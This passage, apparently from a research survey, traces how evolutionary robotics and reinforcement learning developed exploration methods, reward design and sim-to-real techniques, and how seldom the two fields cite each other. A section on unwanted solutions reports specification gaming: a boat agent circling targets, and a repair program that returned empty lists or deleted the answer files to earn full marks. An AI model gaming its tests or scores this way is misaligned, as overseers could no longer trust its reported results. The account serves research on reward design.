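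A maze with a dead end favours a method designed to escape dead ends, so Lehman and Stanley also evolved a walking biped. It resembled Reil and Husbands' biped, with six controlled angles, but its network sensed only whether each foot was touching the ground. Fitness was the square of the distance the robot covered in 15 seconds, or before it fell. For novelty search, the descriptor was the displacement of the robot's centre of mass at one-second intervals, so two gaits that reached the same place in different ways could both count as new.

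Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for selection on distance. The best robot from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from selection on distance covered 6.8. Selection on distance is deceptive because a robot can cover more distance by falling further forwards, whereas an early attempt at a rhythmic step may make it fall sooner. More than 40 per cent of the distance-selected runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, while 80 per cent of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait. Reil and Husbands had produced rhythmic gaits by adding a fitness term for rhythm.

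The averages are still poor for walking robots, and results varied much more between novelty runs. Novelty search also does not select for refinements to a gait once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest starting an ordinary fitness-based search from its best results.

### Keeping different behaviours in the population

Another option is to reward novelty and fitness together. Evolutionary algorithms had long maintained diversity among genomes, the lists of parameters that define each candidate. But two very different networks can produce the same robot behaviour, and a small change to one network can alter the behaviour considerably. Behavioural diversity methods therefore compare what the robots do rather than their genomes.

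Jean-Baptiste Mouret tried this on the same maze in 2009, using Pareto selection with novelty and fitness as separate objectives. Novelty alone found a solution fastest, and the combination found more exact ones. In *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* (2012), he and Stéphane Doncieux compared the main published methods. They argued that evolutionary robotics is especially prone to converge too early because its fitness functions usually reward only success at the task, not how the robot achieves it. Across three robot tasks and two kinds of genome, rewarding behavioural diversity substantially improved the results, and treating it as a separate objective worked best.

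Pareto selection still aims at a good solution to one task. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, changed the aim to finding the best controller of every behavioural type. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the space of descriptors into a grid. A designer of walking robots might use step frequency for one axis and body height for the other, with ten divisions each, giving 100 cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

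1. It tests a batch of random controllers, measures each one's fitness and descriptor, and puts it in the matching cell.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the controller there.
3. It tests the copy and finds the cell that matches the copy's behaviour, which may be far from its parent's.
4. If that cell is empty, or its occupant has lower fitness, the copy takes the place. Otherwise the algorithm discards the copy.
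5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it runs out of time.

A slow, crouching gait never competes with a fast, upright one, so it survives even if its fitness is low, and a mutation may later turn it into something better. Mouret and Clune report that the best solution found this way is often better than the best one from an ordinary search. The algorithm can't aim for an empty cell, because nobody knows in advance which parameters will produce a given behaviour, and some cells may be physically impossible to fill.

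Quality-diversity algorithms look for solutions that are both varied and good. Mouret and Clune name an earlier one, novelty search with local competition, as an inspiration. It rewards novelty but also makes each candidate compete on quality with those that behave similarly. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) used it to collect walking gaits for a robot, combining simulation with tests on the physical machine. Such a collection is also useful after training. In 2015, Antoine Cully, Clune, Mouret and a colleague gave a six-legged robot a map of thousands of gaits. When a leg was damaged, the robot searched the map for a gait that still worked.

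Filling a grid takes many trials. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) tries to reduce that number by exploiting the tendency of the best controllers from different cells to lie in the same small region of parameter space.

### Curiosity in a single learner

Reinforcement learning researchers had started to reward exploration well before novelty search existed. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber described controllers that learn a model of their world and receive extra reward where the model still has something to learn. Later methods reward a learner for reaching states where its predictions are poor, or states that it has seldom visited. A common form of the second, called a count-based bonus, is

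$$r_t' = r_t + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s_t)}}$$

where $N(s_t)$ is the number of visits to the current state and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. A camera image almost never repeats exactly, so in practice the program groups similar states or estimates the count from a learned model.

Lehman and Stanley cited Schmidhuber and others in this line of work and described novelty search as a related idea, but they wanted to imitate the way natural evolution keeps producing new forms without a final objective. The two fields thus reached similar methods from different starting points, and the first documented credit came from evolutionary researchers citing reinforcement learning work.

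The methods also differ in what counts as new. Suppose a robot knows two rooms well and has always visited the left one first. If it then visits the right one first, a count-based bonus gives it almost nothing, because both rooms are familiar, but a descriptor that samples its position throughout the trial would register a new behaviour. If the robot instead explores an unknown third room and returns to where it started, the bonus rewards every step in that room, whereas a descriptor containing only the final position makes the robot look as if it had never moved.

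The timing also differs, because the exploration bonus arrives during the episode and novelty is scored only at the end of the trial. An evolutionary algorithm could still select on the sum of the bonuses. The bonuses don't cancel out as potential-based shaping rewards do, so robots that explore more would get higher totals. This follows from the arithmetic, but the work described here didn't test it.

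Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe another difference between a single learner and a population. They imagine a cross-shaped maze whose four arms require swimming, climbing, walking on sand and walking on ice. A single learner has to master all four skills to explore the maze, but neural networks tend to forget one skill while learning the next. A population can have a specialist for each arm, and the algorithm can later put more effort into whichever arm turns out to hold the reward. The drawback is that the algorithm has to train several policies.

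### Novelty in an evolution strategy

Conti and colleagues brought novelty search to the deep networks and benchmark tasks of reinforcement learning. They did it by changing one term in the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[w F_i + (1-w)N_i\big]\,\epsilon_i$$

$F_i$ is the total reward of the $i$th perturbed policy and $N_i$ is its novelty. With $w = 1$ this is the original method, with $w = 0$ it is novelty search, and with $w = 0.5$ it weights reward and novelty equally. A fourth version starts with $w = 1$, lowers it by 0.05 whenever 50 generations pass without a new best reward, and raises it again when a new best appears. The three versions that use novelty train several policies in turn, with one archive shared among them.

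They tested the methods on the MuJoCo humanoid, with its final position as the descriptor. On open ground, they used nearly the standard reward but accepted travel in any direction. In a second version, they put a three-sided enclosure in front of the robot and rewarded only forward distance, so walking straight ahead led into a trap. These are the median scores of the best policies from ten runs:

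| Method | Open ground | With the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 8,099 | 5.3 |
| Novelty only | 6,011 | 16.5 |
| Equal weights | 6,757 | 31.2 |
| Adaptive weight | 7,923 | 37.1 |

With reward alone, the robot got stuck in the trap every time. Novelty alone avoided it but made slow progress, and the adaptive version first walked in and then got out. On open ground, the novelty-only result is less impressive than it looks, because standing still already earns about 5,000 under the usual reward. Still, a search that ignored reward produced policies that walked. (It did use reward at the end, to choose which policy to return.)

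On 12 Atari video games, novelty alone beat reward alone in only two. Weighting novelty and reward equally did better than reward alone in all five games where the original method had got stuck, and in none of the other seven. In *Seaquest*, where the player controls a submarine, the reward-only policy dived, shot fish and never came up for air, scoring 960. Equal weighting produced a policy that surfaced, which meant giving up points for a while, and scored 2,330. A version that adjusted the weights during training stayed at 960 because its weight on reward could fall no lower than 0.8 over 200 generations. Adjusting the weight every 10 generations fixed the problem.

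The paper credits novelty search and quality diversity throughout, unsurprisingly, since Lehman, Stanley and Clune co-wrote it. It suggests that novelty should be fairly easy to combine with policy gradients. It doesn't establish how much of the benefit came from novelty and how much from training several policies.

*Utilizing Novelty-based Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied the same methods to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Searching for novelty alone made some progress but would have needed many more iterations. Combining novelty with reward worked about as well on the larger network as the original evolution strategy had.

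### Go-Explore

Three of the same researchers then worked with Adrien Ecoffet and Joost Huizinga on a method for single learners. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) identified two weaknesses of exploration bonuses. The first, detachment, arises because a bonus runs out. Suppose a learner explores half of a western maze, drifts into an eastern one and explores all of it. The path back to the unexplored half of the western maze is now familiar and earns almost no bonus, and the learner's network may have forgotten how to follow it.

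The second, derailment, happens because learners explore by adding randomness throughout an episode. If a promising place takes 100 exact actions to reach, and randomness has a 5 per cent chance of spoiling each one, the learner gets back there only 0.6 per cent of the time.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached, grouped into cells, with the sequence of actions that led to each. It picks a cell, favouring promising ones such as those it has seldom visited, and returns there without exploring on the way, usually by restoring a saved state of the simulator. It then takes random actions, adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces the stored sequence for a known cell if it finds a shorter or higher-scoring one. Afterwards, reinforcement learning turns the best sequences into a policy that can cope with randomness, with training starting near the end of each sequence and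 working backwards.

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the 2019 version of Go-Explore scored a mean of 43,763 without game-specific knowledge, while the best methods with exploration bonuses averaged about 11,500. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), a preprint of a 2021 *Nature* paper, added a robot task. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a chosen shelf, and received a reward only for succeeding. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. Neither did a count-based bonus that used the same cells as Go-Explore, although it had 50 times as many frames. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves, and the resulting policies succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

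The comparison with the count-based bonus is useful because both methods had the same information about what counted as new. But Go-Explore could restore the simulator to any earlier state, which a physical robot can't do. Solutions found in a simulator without randomness can also fail when randomness is added. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of crossing a busy road on foot despite a safe bridge nearby, which works if the cars always come at the same moments. They also built a version that returns to earlier states by running a learned policy instead of restoring them.

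The 2019 paper calls Go-Explore an enhanced quality-diversity algorithm based on MAP-Elites. The later paper more cautiously calls it "reminiscent" of MAP-Elites, and both explain the difference. MAP-Elites alters a policy and reruns it from the beginning, while Go-Explore continues from where an earlier attempt stopped. This transfer is well documented, but the people who made the transfer had helped invent the original methods.

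### Gradients inside the grid

Random mutation is inefficient for networks with many thousands of parameters. Olle Nilsson and Antoine Cully addressed this in *Policy Gradient Assisted MAP-Elites* (2021) by combining MAP-Elites with policy gradients from deep reinforcement learning. Their program trains a value network like TD3's on the experience from every trial. It produces half of its new controllers by ordinary variation and the other half by moving a controller's parameters in the direction that raises the estimated value. Every new controller then competes for a cell, as in standard MAP-Elites.

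The gradient improves controllers at the task but tends to make them more alike, while random variation is better at finding new cells. Here the evolutionary method adopted the gradient from reinforcement learning and kept its own grid and competition within cells.

### The choice of descriptor

Novelty search worked in the maze partly because the descriptor suited the task. The algorithm rewarded robots for ending up in new places, and the goal was itself a place, so covering the maze would eventually reach it. Lehman and Stanley also tried a poor descriptor, the robot's distance from the goal, which treats every place on a circle around the goal as the same. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. In *First return, then explore*, cells based on the player's room, position, level and keys raised the mean score on *Montezuma's Revenge* from 43,791 to 1,731,645. Designers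 now put their knowledge of the task into the descriptor instead of the score, and it matters just as much there.

A reasonable reply is that a descriptor requires less knowledge from the designer. A designer would have to know the route to write a good fitness function for the maze, but only that position matters to write the descriptor. The descriptor can also be crude. When Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into a four-by-four grid and treated all positions in a square as identical, the search took about three times as long but still worked.

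Mouret and Clune raise a different objection, that novelty search does poorly in very large behaviour spaces, because it can go on finding new but useless behaviours. The evidence on this is less simple than it sounds. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per trial, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, and performance didn't drop significantly. But when they went back to the final position and removed two outer walls, so that robots could wander off into open space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. What seems to matter is how easily a robot can do something new without learning anything, rather than how many numbers describe it. (Selection on distance solved the open maze in 2 of 100 runs, so it was no alternative.)

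For MAP-Elites, the number of dimensions is a problem in itself. With ten divisions per dimension, six dimensions give a million cells.

Several groups have tried to spare the designer from choosing how to compare behaviors for each task. *Behavioral diversity measures for Evolutionary Robotics* compares robots by their sensor and motor values, which are available on any robot. In Mouret and Doncieux's comparison, a generic distance based on these values did at least as well as distances designed for each task. *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances* proposes using several distances, either by averaging them or by switching between them at random, which takes less computation. For Atari games, Conti and colleagues described behavior by the entire contents of the console's memory at every step. Although this descriptor was not designed for the purpose, it helped when they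 combined novelty with reward.

Descriptors can also be learned. In 2019, Cully trained a network to compress the robot's sensor data into a few numbers, used those numbers as the descriptor, and retrained the network as the collection of behaviours grew. The designer still chooses which data to compress, and the numbers that best reconstruct the data aren't necessarily those that matter for the task.

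Go-Explore gives an idea of what automation can gain. In 2019, its cells were screen images shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels, a size the researchers chose after trying many settings on *Montezuma's Revenge*. With the same settings on *Pitfall*, a game with even rarer rewards, it reached 22 rooms but found no reward. A later version adjusted the shrinking automatically during the search and scored 6,954 on *Pitfall*, slightly above the human average. Other details had also changed, and the researchers still had to write the rule for what makes a good set of cells.

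## Unwanted solutions and unreliable simulators

A deceptive score keeps a search away from good solutions. A search can also score extremely well and still produce a useless robot, either because the score rewards the wrong behaviour or because the simulator permits physically impossible behaviour. If the unwanted behaviour would still score well in the same trial on a perfect physical copy of the robot, the score is at fault, but if it would stop working, the simulator is at fault.

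Researchers in evolutionary computation had traded stories about unwanted solutions and unreliable simulators for decades. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues published 32 of the 90 stories they had collected through mailing lists, told by the people involved. The collection can't show how common such failures are, since contributors naturally sent in striking ones.

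### Scores that reward the wrong behaviour

Peter Krcah evolved creatures made of blocks to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall, motionless towers whose centre of gravity was high before the trial began. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as well. These had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

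Neither score required the whole body to leave the ground, which is what makes something a jump. Measuring the height of the body's lowest point at each moment, and scoring the maximum over the trial, would have excluded both tricks.

GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolution, scores each candidate by the tests it passes. The tests for a sorting program checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score compared each candidate's output with files containing the correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and its competitors received full marks. The researchers fixed such faults by changing the scoring or forbidding the behaviour.

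Sometimes the score measures the right behavior, but a pattern in the test lets a solution score well without learning that behavior. In one experiment in the collection, neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored nearly all their inputs. Food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to switch between eating and not eating. The researchers fixed this by putting the objects in random order.

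OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case from deep reinforcement learning, a boat race. The agent was supposed to finish the course but was rewarded for hitting targets along the way, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. DeepMind (2020) explains this as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed which policy was best. The same fault had made a simulated bicycle ride in circles 18 years before the boat race case. If the whole course had 20 targets and each circle hit 3, an agent that circled seven times would outscore any boat that finished, and an evolutionary algorithm selecting on total points would favour circling too.

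In another case, a simulated robot arm had to push a block to a target point on a table, and the score measured the block's distance from the target. The arm learned to move the table. It is hard to say whether only the score was at fault or the simulator was too. A real arm could also shove a light table, but if the simulator let a heavy table slide, its physics was wrong.

Robot-learning software still contains errors that could reward the wrong movement. For example, the foot-height error in the 2026 library mjlab could have rewarded a policy for lifting the robot's feet when they were only resting on a high stair.

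### Physics that does not exist

Karl Sims, who evolved the 1994 block creatures described earlier, also evolved swimmers. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant during each time step. The resulting errors are small for slow movements but build up in fast ones. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Sims had to correct the simulator before he got creatures that swam plausibly.

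Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, and the time steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a corrective force, which added energy that the robots used to vibrate across the ground. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

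In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and got nearly perfect scores almost immediately. Enormous braking forces exceeded the largest number the simulator could store, so it sometimes recorded them as zero and scored the landing as very gentle.

The evolved humanoids also exploited the simulator, using its joint corrections to throw themselves forward. Pagliuca and his co-authors fixed this by adding a penalty to the score, but such a penalty stops only the trick the designer has seen and leaves the physics unchanged.

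Reinforcement learners find such loopholes as well. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) warn in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* that deep reinforcement learning policies tend to exploit quirks of the simulator. They cite two deep reinforcement learning papers for this and no evolutionary work.

### A warning more than a method

The stories did reach other fields. Lehman and colleagues connected them with AI safety research, where people worry about rewards that look sensible but lead to harmful behaviour. *The many ways AIs behave badly*, an online discussion of the collection, points to a central list of similar cases that Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind maintains under the name "specification gaming". The list records the intended goal, the actual behaviour and the type of algorithm, and includes genetic algorithms alongside reinforcement learners.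 *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, opens with the boat race and an evolved electronic circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

That paper asks when a designer can safely optimise a substitute for the true reward. Call a pair of rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises the substitute while lowering the true reward. Among all policies that may act at random, the paper proves that this is essentially impossible unless one of the rewards is constant (two rewards that rank every policy identically are the obvious exception). A small example shows the difficulty:

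| Policy | True reward | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Gait A | 0 | 0 |
| Gait B | 1 | 2 |
| Gait C | 3 | 3 |
| A or C, chosen by coin toss | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The substitute reward ranks the three gaits correctly, but a learner that moves from the coin toss to gait B raises the substitute reward from 1.5 to 2 and lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 1. If the designer allows only a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs of rewards exist.

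There is much less evidence that the evolutionary cases changed how people write rewards for robots. Lehman and colleagues advise designers to check their simulated solutions regularly and to look for loopholes as an adversary would. This is good advice rather than a technique, and designers of walking rewards could learn it from their own robots. Potential-based shaping, the one technical remedy DeepMind mentions for the boat, came from reinforcement learning research in 1999. The evolutionary cases seem to have served mainly as a warning, mostly to AI safety researchers.

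### How much noise a simulator needs

Evolutionary roboticists did develop a method for dealing with unreliable simulators. The obvious approach is to make the simulator accurate, and Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tried this at Sussex in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), using a small wheeled robot called the Khepera. They measured how its motors and sensors behaved and fitted equations to the results. They then evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and finding a light, with no noise in the simulator, the noise measured on the real robot, or twice that amount. Each combination of task and noise level had five runs. The researchers scored each controller out of 10 for its behaviour in simulation, and again for how closely the real robot reproduced that behaviour.

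| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: behaviour | Obstacles: match with reality | Light: behaviour | Light: match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and the runs few, but the measured level came out best in every column.

In a simulation without noise, one controller circled the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route. It then hit things because its network ignored the sensors on one side.

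The other failure came from too much noise in the simulator. A light-seeking controller used two sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors were lit too weakly for the network to respond to both at once, so the real robot jittered from side to side and made little progress. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings up together, and the robot drove forwards. Evolution had produced a controller that needed the extra noise to work, so the noise had not made it more robust.

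### Making the simulator unreliable on purpose

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, drew the lesson that the extra noise had failed because it was present in every trial. A controller can come to depend on anything that is always there, including randomness. He proposed three steps:

1. List the interactions between robot and surroundings that the behaviour needs, and model those.
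2. Vary everything else in the simulator from trial to trial, so much that no controller relying on it can score well consistently.
3. Vary the needed interactions too, but only slightly, to cover the errors in the model.

Suppose that controller A scores 200 when some quirk of the simulator is present and 50 when it isn't, while controller B scores 170 either way. Selection favours A if the quirk is always present, but if it is present in only a third of the trials, A averages 100 and selection favours B. This requires a fitness score averaged over several trials, because on any single trial A has a one-in-three chance of outscoring B.

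Jakobi called the result a minimal simulation, and his first test shows how little it can contain. A Khepera robot had to drive down a corridor, pass a lamp on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. Its infrared sensors reached only about 8 cm, so nearly everywhere in the maze it sensed only straight walls. Jakobi therefore modelled only an endless straight corridor. At the end of the first corridor, the program turned the simulated robot 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second.

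The simulated junction had a wall behind the robot, where a real junction has an opening. Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall useless by setting them to their maximum in some trials, low in others, and random in others, so only controllers that ignored them scored well every time. He also varied the robot's starting angle, the position and length of the lit section, and the corridor width (13 to 23 cm).

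The simulator took about 300 lines of code and covered the equivalent of 17 months of real trials in about four hours. The real robot turned the right way in all 60 test runs. Twenty of those were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in training.

The second test used the Sussex camera robot that Harvey and colleagues had trained in stages to approach a paper triangle and not a rectangle. They had evolved its controllers on the physical robot, so there was no simulator to exploit, but the controllers came to depend on the laboratory's lighting. The controllers succeeded about 80 per cent of the time under suitable conditions and failed when someone opened the blinds. They failed completely when the researchers hung lamps that flashed at different rates.

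Jakobi's simulator made almost no attempt to reproduce this lighting. It gave every pixel a brightness from 0 to 15:

| What the pixel shows | Possible values |
|---|---|
| White triangle or square | 14 to 15 |
| Dark wall | 0 to 13 |
| Floor or ceiling | 0 to 15 |

In some trials the values within these ranges changed over time, in others they changed as the robot turned, and in others they stayed constant. A controller could rely only on the shapes being brighter than the walls, and could learn nothing from the floor or ceiling. The real robot reached the triangle in 195 of 200 runs under the flashing lamps.

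This is a striking improvement on evolution in the real world, but the comparison is not clean because Jakobi also replaced the original networks and evolutionary algorithm. He had first tried them in his simulator, and no reliable controller evolved. Some of the gain may come from the new networks. His failed attempts also illustrate a limit he acknowledged, which is that the search finds nothing that works when there is too much variation. The method also works only for behaviours that depend on a few simple interactions, as these two did.

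### Domain randomization

Twenty years later, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. They used only simulated images and did not try to make them realistic. For each image, they randomly chose colours and patterns for the objects, table, floor and robot, moved the lights and camera, and added up to ten irrelevant objects. On real images the network was accurate to about 1.5 cm, and a robot arm using its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. Training without the irrelevant objects raised the error on cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

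This was supervised learning, with the correct position given for every image, and ordinary planning software moved the arm. Peng and colleagues applied the idea to a reinforcement learning policy. Their arm had to push a puck to a target, with a reward of 0 for each step on which the puck was at the target and −1 otherwise. They randomized 95 properties of the simulator, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the delay between actions. On the real arm:

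| Training | Success on the real robot | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized, policy with memory | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized, policy given the last 8 states and actions | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized, no memory | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomized, no memory | 0% | 10 |
| As the first row, but with fixed delays | 29% | 17 |
| As the first row, but without sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

The later work closely matches Jakobi's, step by step. Tobin's random textures correspond to his second step, since they make colour useless and leave shape as the only reliable cue. Peng's varied masses and friction correspond to his third, since the policy still needs the physics but has to tolerate errors in it. Peng's team also held most properties fixed within an episode and redrew them for the next one, as Jakobi recommended. They followed his rule for noise in one respect, because the delays changed at every timestep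 but how much they varied changed only between episodes.

Their sensor noise, however, stayed at the same relative level throughout training. Jakobi had warned against this, but the policy still did much better with the noise than without it, so a steady level of noise evidently isn't always harmful. The 1995 failure came from a controller that happened to depend on noise at twice the real level.

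Evolutionary robotics and reinforcement learning average over simulator versions at different stages. Evolutionary methods had to test each controller in eight or ten versions of the simulator before scoring it. A reinforcement learner can train in one version per episode, because it has only one policy and averages its updates over many episodes.

Neither form of the method corrects a faulty score. Krcah's toppling creatures would have beaten the jumpers under any friction or gravity setting. Randomization also doesn't remove a bug that every version of the simulator shares. If all the versions push a joint back in the same way when it passes its limit, a policy can depend on that push in all of them. Varying physical constants is not enough for Jakobi's second step, which requires the designer to notice what the simulator gets wrong. He called this the hardest part.

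### What the later work added

Earlier robots already used vision, but the successors to the 1997 work operated at a larger scale. A typical network on the Sussex robot used 8 pixels, while Tobin's used a 224 by 224 image. Peng's team trained on about 100 million samples.

Peng's use of memory was a larger change. Jakobi wanted controllers that worked whatever the variation, and left the method to evolution. Peng's network has a separate branch that summarises past states and actions, from which the policy can infer the properties of the arm and puck and adjust. During training, the value function also receives the true masses and friction, which are not given to the policy. This technique isn't available to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, which has no value function.

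Later researchers also stopped setting fixed ranges by hand. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) adjusts them from real data. According to *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020), the method repeatedly changes the distribution of simulators so that the policy behaves similarly in simulation and reality. Automatic domain randomization instead uses a curriculum, making the simulated conditions harder as training goes on. This deals with the problem Jakobi ran into, where a search facing the full variation from the start may find nothing.

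In practice, the two approaches to simulators are now combined. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual procedure as calibrating the simulator against the real machine, then randomizing its parameters around the calibrated values, often with a policy that has memory. Researchers now commonly train legged robots this way. To train the policy that climbed real stairs, Rudin and colleagues varied the ground's friction, added sensor noise and pushed the simulated robots. The 2025 library MuJoCo Playground varies friction and body masses for its legged robots.

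Neither founding paper cites Jakobi or any other work in evolutionary robotics, though Tobin and colleagues list 54 references and Peng and colleagues list 40. Both papers use the phrase "reality gap", which was in the title of the 1995 Sussex paper. Both cite two earlier papers for the idea of varying the physics. In a 2015 paper, Mordatch, Lowrey and Todorov planned a small humanoid's movements to work across a set of different models. In a 2017 paper, Antonova and others randomized friction and delays to teach a robot to pivot a tool in its gripper. Tobin's team names Sadeghi and Levine's work on flying a quadrotor through varied simulated corridors as the closest to its own.

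Researchers working on simulation and real robots took some notice of evolutionary robotics. For example, *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Biped Locomotion* (2019) cites the 2015 paper by Cully and his colleagues on the six-legged robot that recovered from damage.

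## Who cited whom, and why so seldom

The founding papers on domain randomization cited no evolutionary robotics, and the main surveys of curricula left incremental evolution out of their histories. Nobody seems to have counted citations between the two fields across many papers and years, so it is unclear how typical these gaps are.

*The laws of the evolution of research fields* (2018) measures how evolutionary robotics grew, discipline by discipline. Computer science, engineering and mathematics produce 80 per cent of the field's papers. The role of computer science has grown since the 1990s, so evolutionary robotics has been moving towards the discipline where most reinforcement learning researchers work. But these figures don't show what the papers cite.

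*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) uses a method that could be used to count citations between evolutionary robotics and deep reinforcement learning. It studies two other groups in AI that have worked in parallel with little contact. One builds reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and the other designs evaluation metrics. The analysis looks for keywords in the title or abstract of each cited paper, such as "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" for the reward-model side, and finds that papers on reward models mostly cite each other. The same keywords would need care here, because the evolution-strategy paper by Salimans and his co-authors has "reinforcement learning" in its title.

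### Reference lists, read by hand

The alternative is to read reference lists one at a time, which gives a much smaller sample:

| Paper | Field | Works listed | From the other field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues, 2021 | Reinforcement learning | 30 | 1, the paper on POET |
| Ji and colleagues, 2022 | Reinforcement learning | 23 | None |
| Jeon and colleagues, 2023 | Reinforcement learning | 28 | None |
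| Nelson and colleagues, 2009 | Evolutionary robotics | 110 | 1, on combining genetic programming with reinforcement learning |
| Milano and Nolfi, 2022 | Evolutionary robotics | 31 | 16, mostly deep reinforcement learning algorithms and test tasks |

Adding the two domain-randomization papers brings the reinforcement learning side to five reference lists with 175 references, of which POET is the only evolutionary work. Five papers are too few to establish a rate. Even if 45 per cent of all such papers cited evolutionary work on fitness design, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that none of five randomly chosen papers did. These five weren't chosen at random, and the newest is from 2023, so citation habits may have changed since.

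Age explains part of the gap, since most papers cite mainly recent work. Of the 28 references in the humanoid study by Jeon and colleagues, 24 are from 2010 or later. The other four, from 1998 to 2009, all concern reward shaping in reinforcement learning. The team did cite older work on rewards, but only from its own field.

The survey by Nelson and colleagues was too early to cite deep reinforcement learning, but it also omits potential-based shaping, then ten years old, and Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, then eleven. Nelson and colleagues do remark that methods with a single learning agent also depend on a fitness function. They conclude, without giving a reference, that non-evolutionary attempts had generally run into the same problem of how to drive learning without building in a solution the designer already knows.

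Milano and Nolfi cite far more from the other side because they were comparing the two kinds of algorithm. They devote a section to reward shaping but do not list Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper on potential-based shaping. Where they warn that added rewards can produce useless behaviour, they cite a 1999 paper by Andrychowicz and others that matches nothing in their reference list. The year matches the potential-based shaping paper, and Andrychowicz is the lead author of two deep reinforcement learning papers that they do list, from 2017 and 2018. They may have known the shaping paper and garbled the reference, so a missing citation does not prove that a writer was unaware of the work.

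*Beyond black-box optimization*, Doncieux and Mouret's 2014 review of how evolutionary roboticists direct selection, cites a paper with "reward shaping" in its title, but Doncieux wrote that paper himself.

### Two papers from 1994

The fields had common ancestors. In *Robot Shaping* (1994), Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti trained simulated and real robots on tasks such as following a light. The learner was a classifier system, a collection of if-then rules that compete to control the robot. Rewards strengthened the rules that had led to them, and a genetic algorithm bred new rules from the strong ones. The program combined reinforcement learning with evolution, though only the rules inside a single robot's controller evolved.

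Another program acted as the trainer, monitoring the robot and rewarding each step that brought it closer to the behaviour the designers wanted. The designers could also train simple behaviours separately and then teach the robot to coordinate them, much as Lewis, Fagg and Solidum had evolved oscillating legs before evolving a walk.

Maja Matarić's *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, from the same year, dealt with a group of mobile robots that had to collect pucks and bring them home. A single reward for delivering a puck came too rarely to teach them much. She added rewards for events along the way, such as picking up a puck, and "progress estimators", which rewarded a robot for getting closer to home while carrying one. The robots learned best with both kinds of reward. In the classification by Nelson and colleagues, this would be a tailored function, since it combines a measure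 of success with rewards for particular behaviors.

Matarić and Dorigo also worked on evolved robots. In 1996 Matarić and Dave Cliff, one of the Sussex group, published a review of the difficulties of evolving controllers for physical robots, and it is the first reference in the 2009 survey. Dorigo's name appears in four of the survey's references, including one on evolved swarms that he wrote with Trianni, Nolfi, Floreano and others. Yet neither the survey nor *Beyond black-box optimization* lists either of the 1994 papers on rewards. Evolutionary roboticists may have regarded those papers as belonging to a different subject. Lack of contact can't be the reason, because they plainly knew both researchers.

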